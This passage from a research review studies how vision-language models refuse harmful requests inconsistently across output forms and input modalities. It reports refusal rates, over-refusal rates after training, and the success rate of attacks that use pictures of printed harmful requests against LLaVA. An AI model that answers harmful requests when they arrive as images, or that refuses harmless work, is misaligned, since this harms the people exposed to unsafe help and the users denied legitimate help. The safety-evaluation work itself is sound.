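| Direct training | From a few hundred refusals to tens of thousands of labelled queries | Fine-tuning, with no extra work at run time | From almost no loss to a severe one | A small gain on SMID and a large one in a test of robot safety |

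The robot-safety result comes from Shayegani and colleagues, who studied a related inconsistency. They gave models the same picture and harmful question twice, asking once for an answer in words and once for a point or box on the picture. On one set of requests, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of the time when asked to answer in words but only 9.7% when asked to mark the picture.

After training on 120 to 300 refusals and a few thousand harmless examples, the model's refusal rate for marking rose to 96.5% on that set. On requests about robots causing physical harm, which the training didn't include, the rate rose from 4.9% to 68.9%, and refusals in words rose from 45.7% to 79.9%.

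The form of the examples mattered more than their topic. When all safety examples that involved marking were left out, the model refused fewer marking requests than before training. Leaving out the harmless examples in words raised over-refusal on a separate test to 55.0%, compared with 24.7% after the full training and 15.3% before training. If input modality works the same way, safety training would need both harmful and harmless pictures.

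### Verdicts can change while the gap stays

No published study appears to have measured the modality gap before and after training on harmful images. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* made this comparison only for ordinary instruction tuning, which isn't meant to correct a model's judgments about harm.

The unlearning experiments partly answer this question. Training LLaVA on text changed only a small set of added weights inside the language model. The encoder, the adapter and the word embeddings stayed fixed, so the distance between image tokens and word embeddings at the language model's input could not have changed, but LLaVA's attack success rate on pictures of printed requests still fell from 86% to 1%. This improvement therefore did not require closing the gap at the input, at least for printed words.

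The gap could still have changed in deeper layers. The study compared hidden states before and after unlearning with centred kernel alignment, which scores 1 when the inputs keep the same arrangement relative to one another. LLaVA's hidden states for harmful pictures scored 0.95, and the researchers conclude that training moved the boundary between answering and refusing rather than the representations. But this measure can't show whether the modality gap narrowed, because it subtracts the average from each set of hidden states. If training had moved every picture's hidden state the same distance towards text, the score would still be 1.

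Shayegani and colleagues also froze the encoder and adapter. After training, the hidden states for harmful requests had moved towards the refusal direction, while those for harmless requests stayed near the harmless reference, so the shift wasn't uniform. But both kinds of request contained the same picture, which means this doesn't measure a gap between image and text inputs either.

For contrastive encoders, *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the effect of the modality gap depends on how a system uses the embeddings. Researchers could test whether a VLM's verdicts can become consistent while the gap remains by repeating Qu and colleagues' training, then measuring the gap at every layer and comparing the model's verdicts on the same scenes shown in pictures and described in words.
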